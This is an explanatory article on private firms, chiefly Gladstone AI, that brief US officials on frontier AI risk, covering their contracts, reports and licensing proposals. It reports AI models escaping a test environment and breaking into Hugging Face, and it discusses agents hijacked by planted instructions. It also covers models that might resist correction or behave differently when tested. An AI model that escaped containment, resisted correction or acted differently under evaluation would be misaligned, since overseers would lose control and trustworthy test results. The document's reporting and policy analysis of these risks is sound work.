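# Government Briefings by Private AI Safety Firms in the United States

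## Who briefs US officials on frontier AI risk

A few private US companies brief government officials on how the most capable AI systems might cause mass harm. Some do this under contract, some apparently for no fee, and some while selling training or software to the same agencies. Gladstone AI is the best documented of them. It had four people in March 2024, when TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* broke the news of its $250,000 risk study for the State Department. Another was Gryphon Scientific, whose executive chair at the time, the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, advised senators on AI and biological weapons in 2023. He has also briefed White House officials.

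Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The systems that qualify change quickly. In early 2024, the usual examples were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. By December 2026, the Associated Press was describing models that solve complex multistep problems on their own, write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

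The federal government has a narrower term, "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 executive order gave agencies 60 days to define the term, and a classified benchmarking process determines which systems qualify. The process tests cyber capabilities, so a model that raises concerns about biological risks could still fall outside the definition.

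### The two dangers

Most of the briefings concern weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the use of AI to carry out biological, chemical, cyber or other attacks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) treated these as separate categories in *Defense in Depth*, Gladstone's study for the State Department. They wrote that advanced systems could help to "design and even execute catastrophic biological, chemical, or cyber attacks", and they saw reason to believe that such systems may be uncontrollable if developers keep to current techniques. They used "catastrophic" for harms up to and including human extinction, and much of the later dispute about exaggeration stems from that choice.

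Casagrande once gave officials a physical demonstration of the weaponization risk. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he entered the White House grounds with a small black box holding a dozen test tubes. The tubes contained ingredients that could have started a pandemic in the right combination, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

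Loss of control was for years more speculative than weaponization, and officials had no agreed name for an instance of it until October 2026. That month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* in the National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight of it. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting hostile instructions in the text it reads, the agencies treat its resulting actions as instructed, so the case is closer to weaponization.

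A well-known case of AI models acting without instructions came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped the test environment, gone online and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts code for software developers, The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

### What a briefing is in practice

A briefing is a meeting or course in which outsiders explain a subject to officials. Sometimes officials request it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited fellow lawmakers to a private session on AI risks, according to the Hindustan Times in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, and within days Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified one for all senators. Outsiders seem to make the first approach just as often. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told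 GZERO Media in *Avoiding extinction* that after GPT-3's release in 2020, he and his colleagues concluded that the government needed to catch up and began briefing it. Many of the first officials they met agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them.

Audiences vary widely. Harris said his ranged from cabinet secretaries to "working-level action officers", the staff who handle a file day to day. For the State Department study, Gladstone also held workshops with specialists in weapons of mass destruction from several agencies and asked them to challenge its draft recommendations. Sessions in Congress tend to be looser. The Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where AI executives and academics took questions on chatbots that handle sensitive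 government data, pornographic deepfakes and how a district might attract AI firms. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

It is often unclear whether anyone pays for these briefings. Neither TIME nor GZERO Media mentions a fee for Gladstone's early ones. In a press release, Gladstone AI (2024) says it operates for profit, earns most of its revenue from government and avoids money from venture capital or donors. Unpaid briefings can still be valuable to a firm with that business model. After Gladstone briefed a State Department bureau, the bureau put the 2022 study out to tender, and Gladstone won the contract.

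Contracts appear in federal spending data and hearings have transcripts, but the only record of a private meeting is usually the participants' own accounts. For example, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) stated that an unredacted second Gladstone report had circulated inside the White House. Perrigo's source was the Gladstone report's authors, and the White House did not respond to his request for comment.

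### Five arrangements

The same people can reach the same officials in at least five ways, and the route affects how far outsiders can check the advice.

In June 2024, Gladstone announced a briefing series for Congress called "Safety Forward". In the first installment, a policy guide on its website, Gladstone urged lawmakers to consider licensing for AI developers, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The announcement lists no client or price, so the series may have been unpaid.

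Agencies can buy training courses for their staff. Training is Gladstone's main registered line of business. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* lists the company under the federal industry code for computer training, and Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* classes its Air Force work as mostly education and training. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC* puts the company's active Air Force obligations, the sums the government has committed, at $1,436,000. Of that, $720,000 appears to belong to a contract on flight testing. The remaining $716,000 is probably for training, though the listings don't include a syllabus or attendees' names. Sweetspot's listing also omits the State Department contract, so records of even paid work can be incomplete.

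Gladstone's contract with the State Department is the standard example of a commissioned study, in which an agency sets a question and pays for a written answer. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 government employees, experts and workers at AI companies, and delivered a 247-page report in February 2024. The first page carries a disclaimer that the report does not reflect the views of the State Department. Commissioning a study does not commit officials to act on it.

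In a software sale, the agency wants a working tool and may have no interest in the seller's views on AI risk. Gladstone says it was the first company to deliver an application built on GPT-4 to the Air Force, and the vendor-directory entry *Gladstone AI* describes a web application that helps government buyers search and summarize procurement contracts. The flight-testing contract resembles a software sale and is much better documented. HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025) reports that the Air Force awarded it in June 2025 as a commercial purchase, after receiving one bid, with a three-year term and a ceiling of $4,999,999. The entries do not specify how much of the work is software. The $720,000 committed so far is nearly three times what the State Department paid for the risk study.

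Testimony to Congress leaves the fullest record. On June 4, 2026, Jack Cable, who runs a small company called Corridor Security, testified under oath before a House cybersecurity subcommittee, alongside witnesses from Google, the Frontier Model Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. According to the transcript, Cable's company sells a platform that finds flaws in code as people or AI tools write it, and AI coding tools were among the subjects of the hearing. The chairman, Andy Ogles, mentioned in his opening remarks that the committee had also held roundtables and briefings with the leading AI laboratories, but the transcript contains only that one sentence about them.

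### The other advisers

Small firms compete for officials' attention with several other kinds of adviser. AI companies brief the government on their own models, as the laboratories did for Ogles's committee. Nonprofits include civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as well as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group founded by the leading AI companies. Think tanks publish research and send their staff to testify. For example, Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute gave a House committee written evidence on China's efforts to acquire American AI capabilities (Mahmood, 2026).

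A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is privately run but sponsored by the government, which restricts its outside work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal for the Defense Department to designate qualified FFRDCs to assess the government's standards for evaluating frontier AI. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's models, often for a fee from that developer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would create a federal official who could license independent assessors of AI companies.

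The government also has its own testers, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

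People move between these categories. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, was Gladstone's chief executive when it briefed the State Department. He co-wrote the study, then left to start a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums) to campaign for AI safety legislation. He spoke at the April 2026 House roundtable as president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network.

### Conflicts of interest, and what people disagree about

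In US procurement, a contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other work or interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Such a conflict can exist even if the contractor acts in good faith and gives good advice. Similarly, a home inspector who also owns a roofing company may be honest and right when he tells a buyer that the roof needs replacing, but the buyer has reason to want a second opinion because the inspector earns more if it does. Whether the federal rules on these conflicts apply to an unpaid talk is a separate legal question.

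A firm's ties to AI developers can give it both expertise and a conflict of interest. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum on AI risk that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with the developers of leading language models since February of that year to test whether the models could help someone cause harm with biology. That work made his evidence worth hearing, but it also gave his firm an interest in how senators viewed both the danger and the developers. He disclosed the work near the start of his statement.

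Supporters of such firms point to the government's difficulty in hiring AI talent. The America First Policy Institute argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal hiring is slow and that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even to middling AI talent. The State Department paid Gladstone about the same amount for its entire study. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credits Gladstone with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT came out, though his quotation comes from the company's own press release.

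Others think the firms overstate the danger. President Trump expressed this view most bluntly in September 2026, when he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more measured about Gladstone's study. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), he found "a lot of hype" alongside many real threats. The Hugging Face break-in has since made it hard to dismiss loss of control altogether, but loss of control on that scale is far from extinction.

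A third complaint concerns Gladstone's motive. TIME observed in passing that Gladstone, which runs technical briefings for government employees, had recommended in its plan that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI. All three views could be true, since Gladstone may have told officials something important before almost anyone else did, overstated the danger, and won business by doing so.

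## How Gladstone AI went from briefing officials to a State Department contract

### From a startup to briefings

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, came to government from the startup world. Jeremie told GZERO Media that they had founded an AI company in 2016 and that another firm had since acquired it. The company was probably SharpestMinds, which went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator in early 2018. A startup-directory entry, *SharpestMinds*, names Edouard as a founder and describes a mentoring service for aspiring data scientists, who paid from their first year's salary once they found work. This business was closer to training people than to building frontier models, and training later became a large part of Gladstone's business. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, ran Y Combinator when the brothers took part. According to TIME, they cite this background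 as evidence that they have the industry's interests at heart.

In 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, the brothers first had doubts about where AI was heading, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. GPT-3 convinced them a year later. It was a much larger model of the same general kind, and its greater ability suggested that developers could keep making AI more capable by adding data and computing power. Jeremie said GPT-3 had given them a "slope" and a "y-intercept", the two numbers that define a straight line. Two models are little evidence of a trend, and the brothers checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other laboratories before deciding to leave their company.

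They spent the next 12 months doing technical research and briefing senior defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. By late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, they were also teaching senior American officials courses on generative AI, the language models behind it, and the dangers that might follow if developers kept scaling those models up.

Jeremie told VentureBeat that almost any policymaker in those years would take AI safety researchers' warnings seriously if someone explained them clearly. But he said policymakers did not know what to do about the warnings, and that the subject became more polarized after ChatGPT. Jeremie was recalling people he was selling to, and the only named official who supports part of his account is Steve Bunnell, a former Homeland Security adviser whose praise appears in Gladstone's press release.

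Sources disagree about when Gladstone began, apparently because it has two corporations. GZERO Media's account implies 2021, and VentureBeat gives 2022. HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa* lists a Virginia corporation, Gladstone AI USA, Inc., founded on October 7, 2021, which registered for federal work eight days later as a management consultancy. A Delaware corporation, Gladstone.AI, Inc., dates from August 23, 2022, and registered in March 2023 under the code for computer training. HigherGov lists the Delaware company as a parent with one subsidiary, presumably the Virginia one. The business therefore seems to have started in 2021 and taken its present corporate form in 2022. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, founded it with the Harrises.

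### The bureau and its tender

Many officials had told the Harrises that AI risk was another office's job. In late 2021, they found an office that accepted it might be responsible, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. According to TIME, teams in the bureau have a mandate to work across agencies on risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it invited bids for a study.

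HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) almost certainly reproduces the summary of that tender. The bureau, month, amount and subject all match, though it doesn't name the winner. On October 26 the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund offered $250,000 for a single assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, especially during research and development. US nonprofits, universities and companies could apply until November 28.

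The office wanted applicants to cover both deliberate harm and accidents, including "misalignment", AI safety researchers' term for a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The use of this term in a government notice a month before ChatGPT's release suggests that someone had introduced the office to the field's ideas, and Gladstone's briefings are an obvious possible source. It is unclear whether the firm influenced the wording, or how many rivals it faced.

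TIME reported that the study was meant to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks the bureau monitors. Also in October 2022, the Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study how AI affects arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The board's 68-page assessment came out in November 2023 (Nextgov, *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, 2023), three months before Gladstone finished. The board warned that AI was likely to make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. The Department might therefore have taken up weaponization without Gladstone, but there is less sign that it would have paid for work on loss of control.

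The notice was for a cooperative agreement, although TIME and Jeremie Harris call the award a contract. A cooperative agreement is a form of federal assistance similar to a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. Under a procurement contract, the government buys something for its own use. The difference affects which conflict-of-interest rules apply, and may help explain why Sweetspot's list of Gladstone's federal awards omits the study.

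Sources also differ on the date of the commission. A passage quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* puts it in October 2022, and VentureBeat reports that work started that month. TIME, citing public records, and GZERO Media both give November. The bureau advertised the study in October and could hardly have picked a winner before applications closed at the end of November.

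Funded work probably began in January 2023. HigherGov dates the Virginia corporation's most recent federal award to January 11, 2023, but does not identify the award. Harris and colleagues wrote that they developed their plan over thirteen months, and it was completed in February 2024, which also suggests a January 2023 start. If the January award was the State Department's, it went to the older corporation. Sweetspot's list covers only the newer corporation, which had not yet registered for federal work.

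### Delivery, publication and the Department's silence

Over thirteen months, $250,000 comes to less than $20,000 a month for a study with three authors. The money appears to have paid for more than the final report. Its bibliography lists a 2023 survey of AI technologies by Harris and colleagues, which they labeled "Deliverable 2", so the Department had probably received at least two earlier pieces of work.

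For the final report, Gladstone consulted American, British and Canadian officials, cloud computing companies and AI safety organizations. It also had formal and informal contacts at the AI laboratories. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that these included executives and members of the policy, safety and capabilities teams, and that Gladstone had also sought out people who doubted the risks. He said the founders already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them. Those connections probably made insiders more candid, but they also mean that the 200 or so people consulted were not a representative sample of AI researchers. The interviews can therefore show that a worry exists inside a laboratory, but not how common it is.

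Gladstone delivered the report on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11. TIME, which had obtained a copy beforehand, ran its story the same day. Beall, who had left the firm, also launched his super PAC that day. TIME describes the document that went to the Department as 247 pages long, while Gladstone AI called it a 280-page plan in a press release three months later. The company may have been counting a later or fuller edition, but neither source explains the difference.

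The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI, and no decision appears to have become public since. The same office's later funding shows that it came to treat at least one kind of AI as a proliferation problem. In 2024 it offered $4 million for projects on the risks of AI models that predict or design molecules, with a deadline of November 12, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. The concern is that someone could use these models to develop a toxin or a chemical weapon.

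The program outlasted a change of administration. The U.S. Department of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated on June 29, answers applicants' questions about a funding call with the same title. By then the office belonged to a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

There is little basis for crediting Gladstone with this. The bureau worked on chemical and biological weapons long before anyone briefed it on AI, and the advisory board had given it a similar warning. The molecular-model program also does not address the more unusual half of Gladstone's message, that developers could lose control of a general-purpose system. There is no public sign that the study changed what the bureau does about that risk.

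### Taking the plan to Congress and the White House

The State Department could not have carried out much of the plan even if it had agreed with all of it. Harris and colleagues left it to Congress to create a licensing agency and a liability regime. When the report came out, the brothers told VentureBeat that their next big push would be to brief policymakers faster, with a focus on action by Congress and the executive branch.

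The "Safety Forward" series followed on June 6, 2024. Its first installment, *The National Security Policy Guide for Congress*, condensed the State Department study and compared its recommendations with bills lawmakers had already proposed. The series name refers to when developers address safety. According to Gladstone AI, companies were training powerful models and then testing them for danger. It wanted them to demonstrate "with high confidence" that a model would be safe and secure before they began to develop it.

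That is a demanding standard. Jeremie Harris had told GZERO Media that the technical means to ensure control of AI at about the human level did not yet exist. Applying the rule strictly to such systems would have effectively banned them until someone invented those means.

The guide's proposals on licensing, liability and whistleblowers were more conventional. Tiered licenses would cover model developers, hardware suppliers and data center operators, and liability rules would cover accidents, reckless development and deliberate misuse. Gladstone also asked Congress to hold open hearings on licensing and liability, and to consider how little existing tests can show about a model.

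Edouard Harris said in the same release that he and his brother were somewhat skeptical of regulating frontier AI when they began their investigation, but that people inside the laboratories had persuaded them otherwise. By June 2024 the firm was openly campaigning for legislation. It introduced itself to Congress as the company behind the first such plan commissioned by the US government. The credential was real, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the government had endorsed the plan, when it had only paid for it.

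Gladstone's second major report, on the security of AI data centers, appeared in April 2025. Gladstone says it circulated unredacted in the White House. No federal award traceable to the company appears to have been for this report, so Gladstone may have paid for it itself.

### Products, customers and federal awards

Gladstone describes its business as training programs, AI-powered products and consulting. The training goes back to courses the Harrises taught in 2021. The consulting includes policy work, such as its work for the State Department. The company says it was also one of the first members of the Commerce Department's AI safety consortium, a group of outside organizations that work with the government.

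The best-known product is the application that Gladstone delivered to the Air Force. It must date from between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and June 2024, when Gladstone advertised the application. It may be "AI Observatory", which a vendor directory lists as a contract-search tool for government buyers. Harris and colleagues used the same name in the State Department plan for a government office that would track developments in advanced AI. The tool and the office seem otherwise unrelated.

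Most of the federal money that can be traced to Gladstone has come from the Air Force. Sweetspot counts three Air Force awards to the Delaware corporation but gives two totals for them, $1,286,000 and $1,436,000. Federal Compass' *FLIGHT TEST MODERNIZATION USING ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* lists a $150,000 Air Force order from January 2026, which equals the difference, so the lower total is probably out of date. Two of the three awards are flight-testing orders, so the other $716,000 is probably a single award.

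| Date | Agency | Amount | Competition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably January 11, 2023 | State Department | $250,000 | Open call for a cooperative agreement; number of applicants unknown | AI risk study |
| Unknown | Air Force | $716,000 (by subtraction) | Unknown | Probably training |
| June 20, 2025 | Air Force | $570,000 | Order under a contract open to all bidders; one bid | AI for flight testing |
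| January 30, 2026 | Air Force | $150,000 | Further order under the same contract | AI for flight testing |

These awards total about $1.69 million, roughly 15 percent of it from the State Department. The list may be incomplete, since the only award history HigherGov shows for the Virginia corporation is the date of its latest award. The $716,000 entry is the least certain because the company has a second industry code, for data processing and hosting, so some of that money could have paid for the GPT-4 application.

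The buyer for the flight-testing contract was the 412th Test Wing, part of the Air Force Test Center. Two private contract trackers, HigherGov and Federal Compass, list the same contract number, the same date of June 20, 2025, and the same ceiling of about $5 million. Both can make mistakes. Federal Compass, for example, lists a duration of 36 years but an end date in June 2028, so the duration should evidently be 36 months. The matching records make it fairly certain that the contract exists, but they are not confirmation from the government's own spending database.

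This is an indefinite-delivery contract, a master agreement under which the Air Force can place orders of up to $3 million each as needs arise. The ceiling is the maximum total value of those orders, not the company's income. The first order came on the day of the award, and the first two together account for about 14 percent of the ceiling. Both trackers class the work as research and development. HigherGov records the competition as full and open, with no preference for small businesses, so other companies could bid, but none did.

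The January order is also the clearest public evidence of Gladstone's work in 2026. Its known federal work that year was helping the Air Force use AI in flight tests, which has little obvious connection with the catastrophic risks for which the firm became known. The Air Force can order about $4.3 million more under the contract before it expires in June 2028.

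## What Gladstone's two reports told officials

Gladstone is best known for two long reports on AI and national security. In *Defense in Depth*, which the State Department received in February 2024, Harris and colleagues called for a federal agency that could license the training of large AI models and forbid the largest. Fourteen months later, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how the United States could stop China from stealing or sabotaging its most advanced AI. The State Department paid for the first report, though a notice on its first page disclaims any endorsement. The second report has no known government customer.

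### The case for intervention in 2024

*Defense in Depth* starts with competition between developers. The leading laboratories had all said they intended or expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade. Harris and colleagues defined AGI as a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain, including long-term planning. They thought the first company to build one would probably take most of the profits. In passages that TIME quoted, they concluded that laboratories had an "intense and immediate incentive" to make their systems larger and no comparable incentive to spend money on safety or security, though some did so out of genuine concern.

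Gladstone warned that a rival state could steal a poorly secured laboratory's best model and use it as a weapon, and that a laboratory that neglected safety could lose control of its model. For the second warning, it relied on an argument already common among AI safety researchers. Developers cannot reliably choose which goals a model acquires in training. Most goals are easier to reach with more power and less interference, so a capable system might resist correction even though nobody designed it to.

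The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through the full text section by section in *On the Gladstone Report*. He wrote that the report acknowledged there was no direct evidence either way on how likely loss of control was, and that it had to rely on theory. He shared most of the report's fears but thought it had missed another route to the same outcome. People might deliberately hand decisions over to AI systems because those who did would outcompete those who refused. This could happen even if every system followed its instructions.

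Gladstone argued that both dangers grow as chips, models and know-how spread, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. It thought the government had to act because a company that slows down on its own falls behind. It answered the objection that regulation would hurt American companies by arguing that the rules would affect few developers and that better security would help the United States, since foreign rivals benefit from whatever they steal. It accepted that stopping companies from imposing risks on everyone else would slow development somewhat. Mowshowitz found this persuasive, but noted that Gladstone had not addressed what he considered the best objection, that governments tend to regulate badly.

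### Interim safeguards, training and research

The plan has five "lines of effort", arranged roughly in the order the government could carry them out. The title comes from the security principle of using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

The first line of effort called for the executive branch, over one to three years, to set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose temporary rules on developers, create a task force to oversee those rules, and tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. Gladstone named four laws that might give the president the necessary authority, including the Defense Production Act, but warned that they might not apply. If none did, the government would ask companies to follow the rules voluntarily. Mowshowitz thought the major laboratories would refuse.

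The second would prepare officials for an emergency. Agencies would write contingency plans and agree on "indications and warnings", the intelligence term for observable signs that a crisis may be coming. They would also train staff across government in how advanced AI works and what could go wrong. Mowshowitz had no objection in principle, but he thought the proposed syllabus contained more facts than officials could absorb.

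The authors wanted diplomats to educate foreign policymakers as well, and seem to have advised them to describe specific, tangible threats. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. He thought that most national security officials can imagine a danger only as a concrete scenario, and many only if it involves a foreign human enemy. He wrote that briefers therefore have to emphasize such threats, even though he believed that most of the risk lay elsewhere.

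The third line of effort was funding research, above all on preventing misalignment. Researchers could do some of this work openly on public models. Other projects would need access to companies' private models, which the government could help arrange, and some would be classified.

Gladstone also wanted safety standards, but it acknowledged that testing has limits. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. Developers who run their own tests can manipulate them, and a sufficiently capable model might recognize a test and behave differently during it.

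### Licenses, compute thresholds and model weights

The fourth and most controversial line of effort was for Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration, which would license developers according to how much computation they used to train a model. Regulators can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Mowshowitz gives the following tiers.

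| Tier | Operations used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10²³ | Largely free of controls |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Some duties, including a knowledge test |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Stricter duties, with protection of the model against theft |
| 4 | More than 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now |

The knowledge test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. A Tier 2 model that scored 70 percent would move up to Tier 3, so a developer could not avoid the stricter rules by training a capable model with less compute. The agency could raise the thresholds as evidence of safety grew, or lower them if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

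There was confusion over whether the example cap would have banned existing models. Mowshowitz cited an estimate that OpenAI had used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which would put that model, already on sale, in the forbidden tier along with Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME described the cap as just above the level of GPT-4 and Gemini, which would have required the industry to stop roughly where it stood in early 2024.

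Edouard Harris, the report's lead author, replied in a comment under the post that all the figures were examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds. He said the field was moving too fast for the authors to recommend actual ones. The executive summary also leaves the thresholds to regulators. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the examples as a proposal anyway. He supported a tier system, but could not see anyone realistically proposing a ban below 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the figure in the report.

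Gladstone also wanted limits on publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. According to TIME, Gladstone urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. It took this position because users could cheaply remove the safety features from a published model. Edouard Harris told the magazine that open-source software was generally good for the world and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. Greg Allen, director of an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wondered whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe.

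Gladstone also suggested that the agency explore blocking publication of research that makes AI training more efficient, but conceded that this could harm American industry and might be unworkable. One example it discussed was FlashAttention, a widely used technique for making language models run faster.

Under the plan, developers would also owe a duty of care to prevent accidents and theft, and could face criminal charges for the worst violations. A developer could choose to follow the stricter Tier 3 rules in return for protection from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). In an emergency, the agency could suspend licenses or order a general halt, and companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

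### Breakout timelines

The authors used an "AI breakout timeline" to decide how strict the limits should be. This is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model that equals the current best. The phrase resembles a term from nuclear policy, where "breakout time" usually means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A longer breakout timeline gives the government more time to notice and respond.

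The calculation divides the number of operations needed for training by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that does useful work. The illustrative example used a target breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

If training takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimate Mowshowitz cited, the actor would have to average about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second to finish in those 18 months. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a competent team gets 40 percent of that in practice, it needs about 1,100 chips. The 18 months are Gladstone's figure, and the other inputs are rough outside estimates. On these numbers, a regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would have to keep unlicensed actors below about 1,100 H100s. A reader of Mowshowitz's post put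 Meta's stock at 350,000, enough to do the same training in under two days.

The result depends heavily on progress in algorithms. If someone finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, 1,100 chips can train it in less than two months, and the limit would have to fall to about 110 chips to keep the training time at 18 months. This is why Gladstone considered restricting efficiency research. It acknowledged that controls on computing power could become impractical if such progress went far enough.

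Regulators would choose a target based on how long the contingency planners in the second line of effort needed to respond, and Gladstone did not argue that 18 months was the right one. The scheme therefore depends on officials first working out what they would do with the time.

### International agreement

A national limit would achieve little if developers could train the same models abroad, so the fifth line of effort was diplomatic. The United States would build agreement on the risks, write the safeguards into international law and establish an International AI Agency to check that countries complied. It would also work with its allies to control the supply of AI chips. Harris and colleagues suggested making export licenses depend on technology inside the chips that could reveal large training runs, but warned that overregulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and so weaken American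 influence.

Mowshowitz thought the goal was right but couldn't see why China would agree to a system in which the United States and its allies controlled the chips. The authors acknowledged that reliable verification was still unsolved.

### The evidence behind the 2024 plan

Gladstone did not choose its roughly 200 interviewees at random, and it quoted laboratory staff anonymously. Anonymity protected the staff's jobs but left readers unable to judge how much each of them knew.

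One insider described a laboratory testing newly enhanced AI agents with no monitoring or controls. A researcher recalled colleagues joking that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did. A third insider drew Jeremie Harris aside during a tour and asked him to recommend that the government nationalize frontier AI research, a measure Harris and Harris later called extreme. Stories like these could reveal a serious problem that a company would rather hide, but not how widespread it was. The insiders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe have the same limit.

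Government weapons specialists criticized the draft in workshops. This was a useful check on whether its controls resembled ones that had worked for other weapons, but a weaker check on what it said about loss of control over AI, which has no close equivalent in nuclear or chemical weapons policy.

### Sabotage and Chinese-made parts in the 2025 report

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center builders. They defined superintelligence as AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a national effort to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The brothers took no position on whether to start such a project, but they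 described at length how to run one and what could make it fail.

Gladstone's most quoted claim is that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center. It came from a visit to a working site with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One special forces operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost under $20,000, provided the attackers had the necessary parts. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

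The claim therefore combines two experts' judgments, and nobody tested it. The $2 billion is the value of the whole site, most of which would survive the attack. Harris and Harris also gave the cost of the attack as $20,000 to $30,000, possibly because they were thinking of a second attack, which they priced at under $30,000. Their advice depends less on these figures than the headline does, because they estimated that the defense would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. That would be cheap protection for a site of that value even if an attack cost many times what the operator thought.

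Repairs take so long partly because transformers and other electrical equipment can take years to arrive. Chinese companies make many of the parts. According to Harris and Harris, most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and some data center parts have no supplier outside China. They predicted that Chinese deliveries would slow "mysteriously" as China kept equipment for its own data centers. They acknowledged that these delays would look just like the effect of rising demand, which makes the prediction hard to test.

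Another weak point was the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and network connections and keeps working when the server is switched off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of them. Harris and Harris had no proof that China had compromised the company, but argued that it was too attractive a target to ignore. They recommended an American-made replacement and wanted as many critical components as possible to be made in the United States.

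### Theft of models

Harris and Harris wrote that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience gave them the same assessment. Insiders had also told them during the earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. As public evidence, they cited Chinese attempts to hack OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms. Those cases show that China was spying on American AI companies, but neither involved a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In 2024, Mowshowitz had thought it strange that no stolen model had ever turned up in public.

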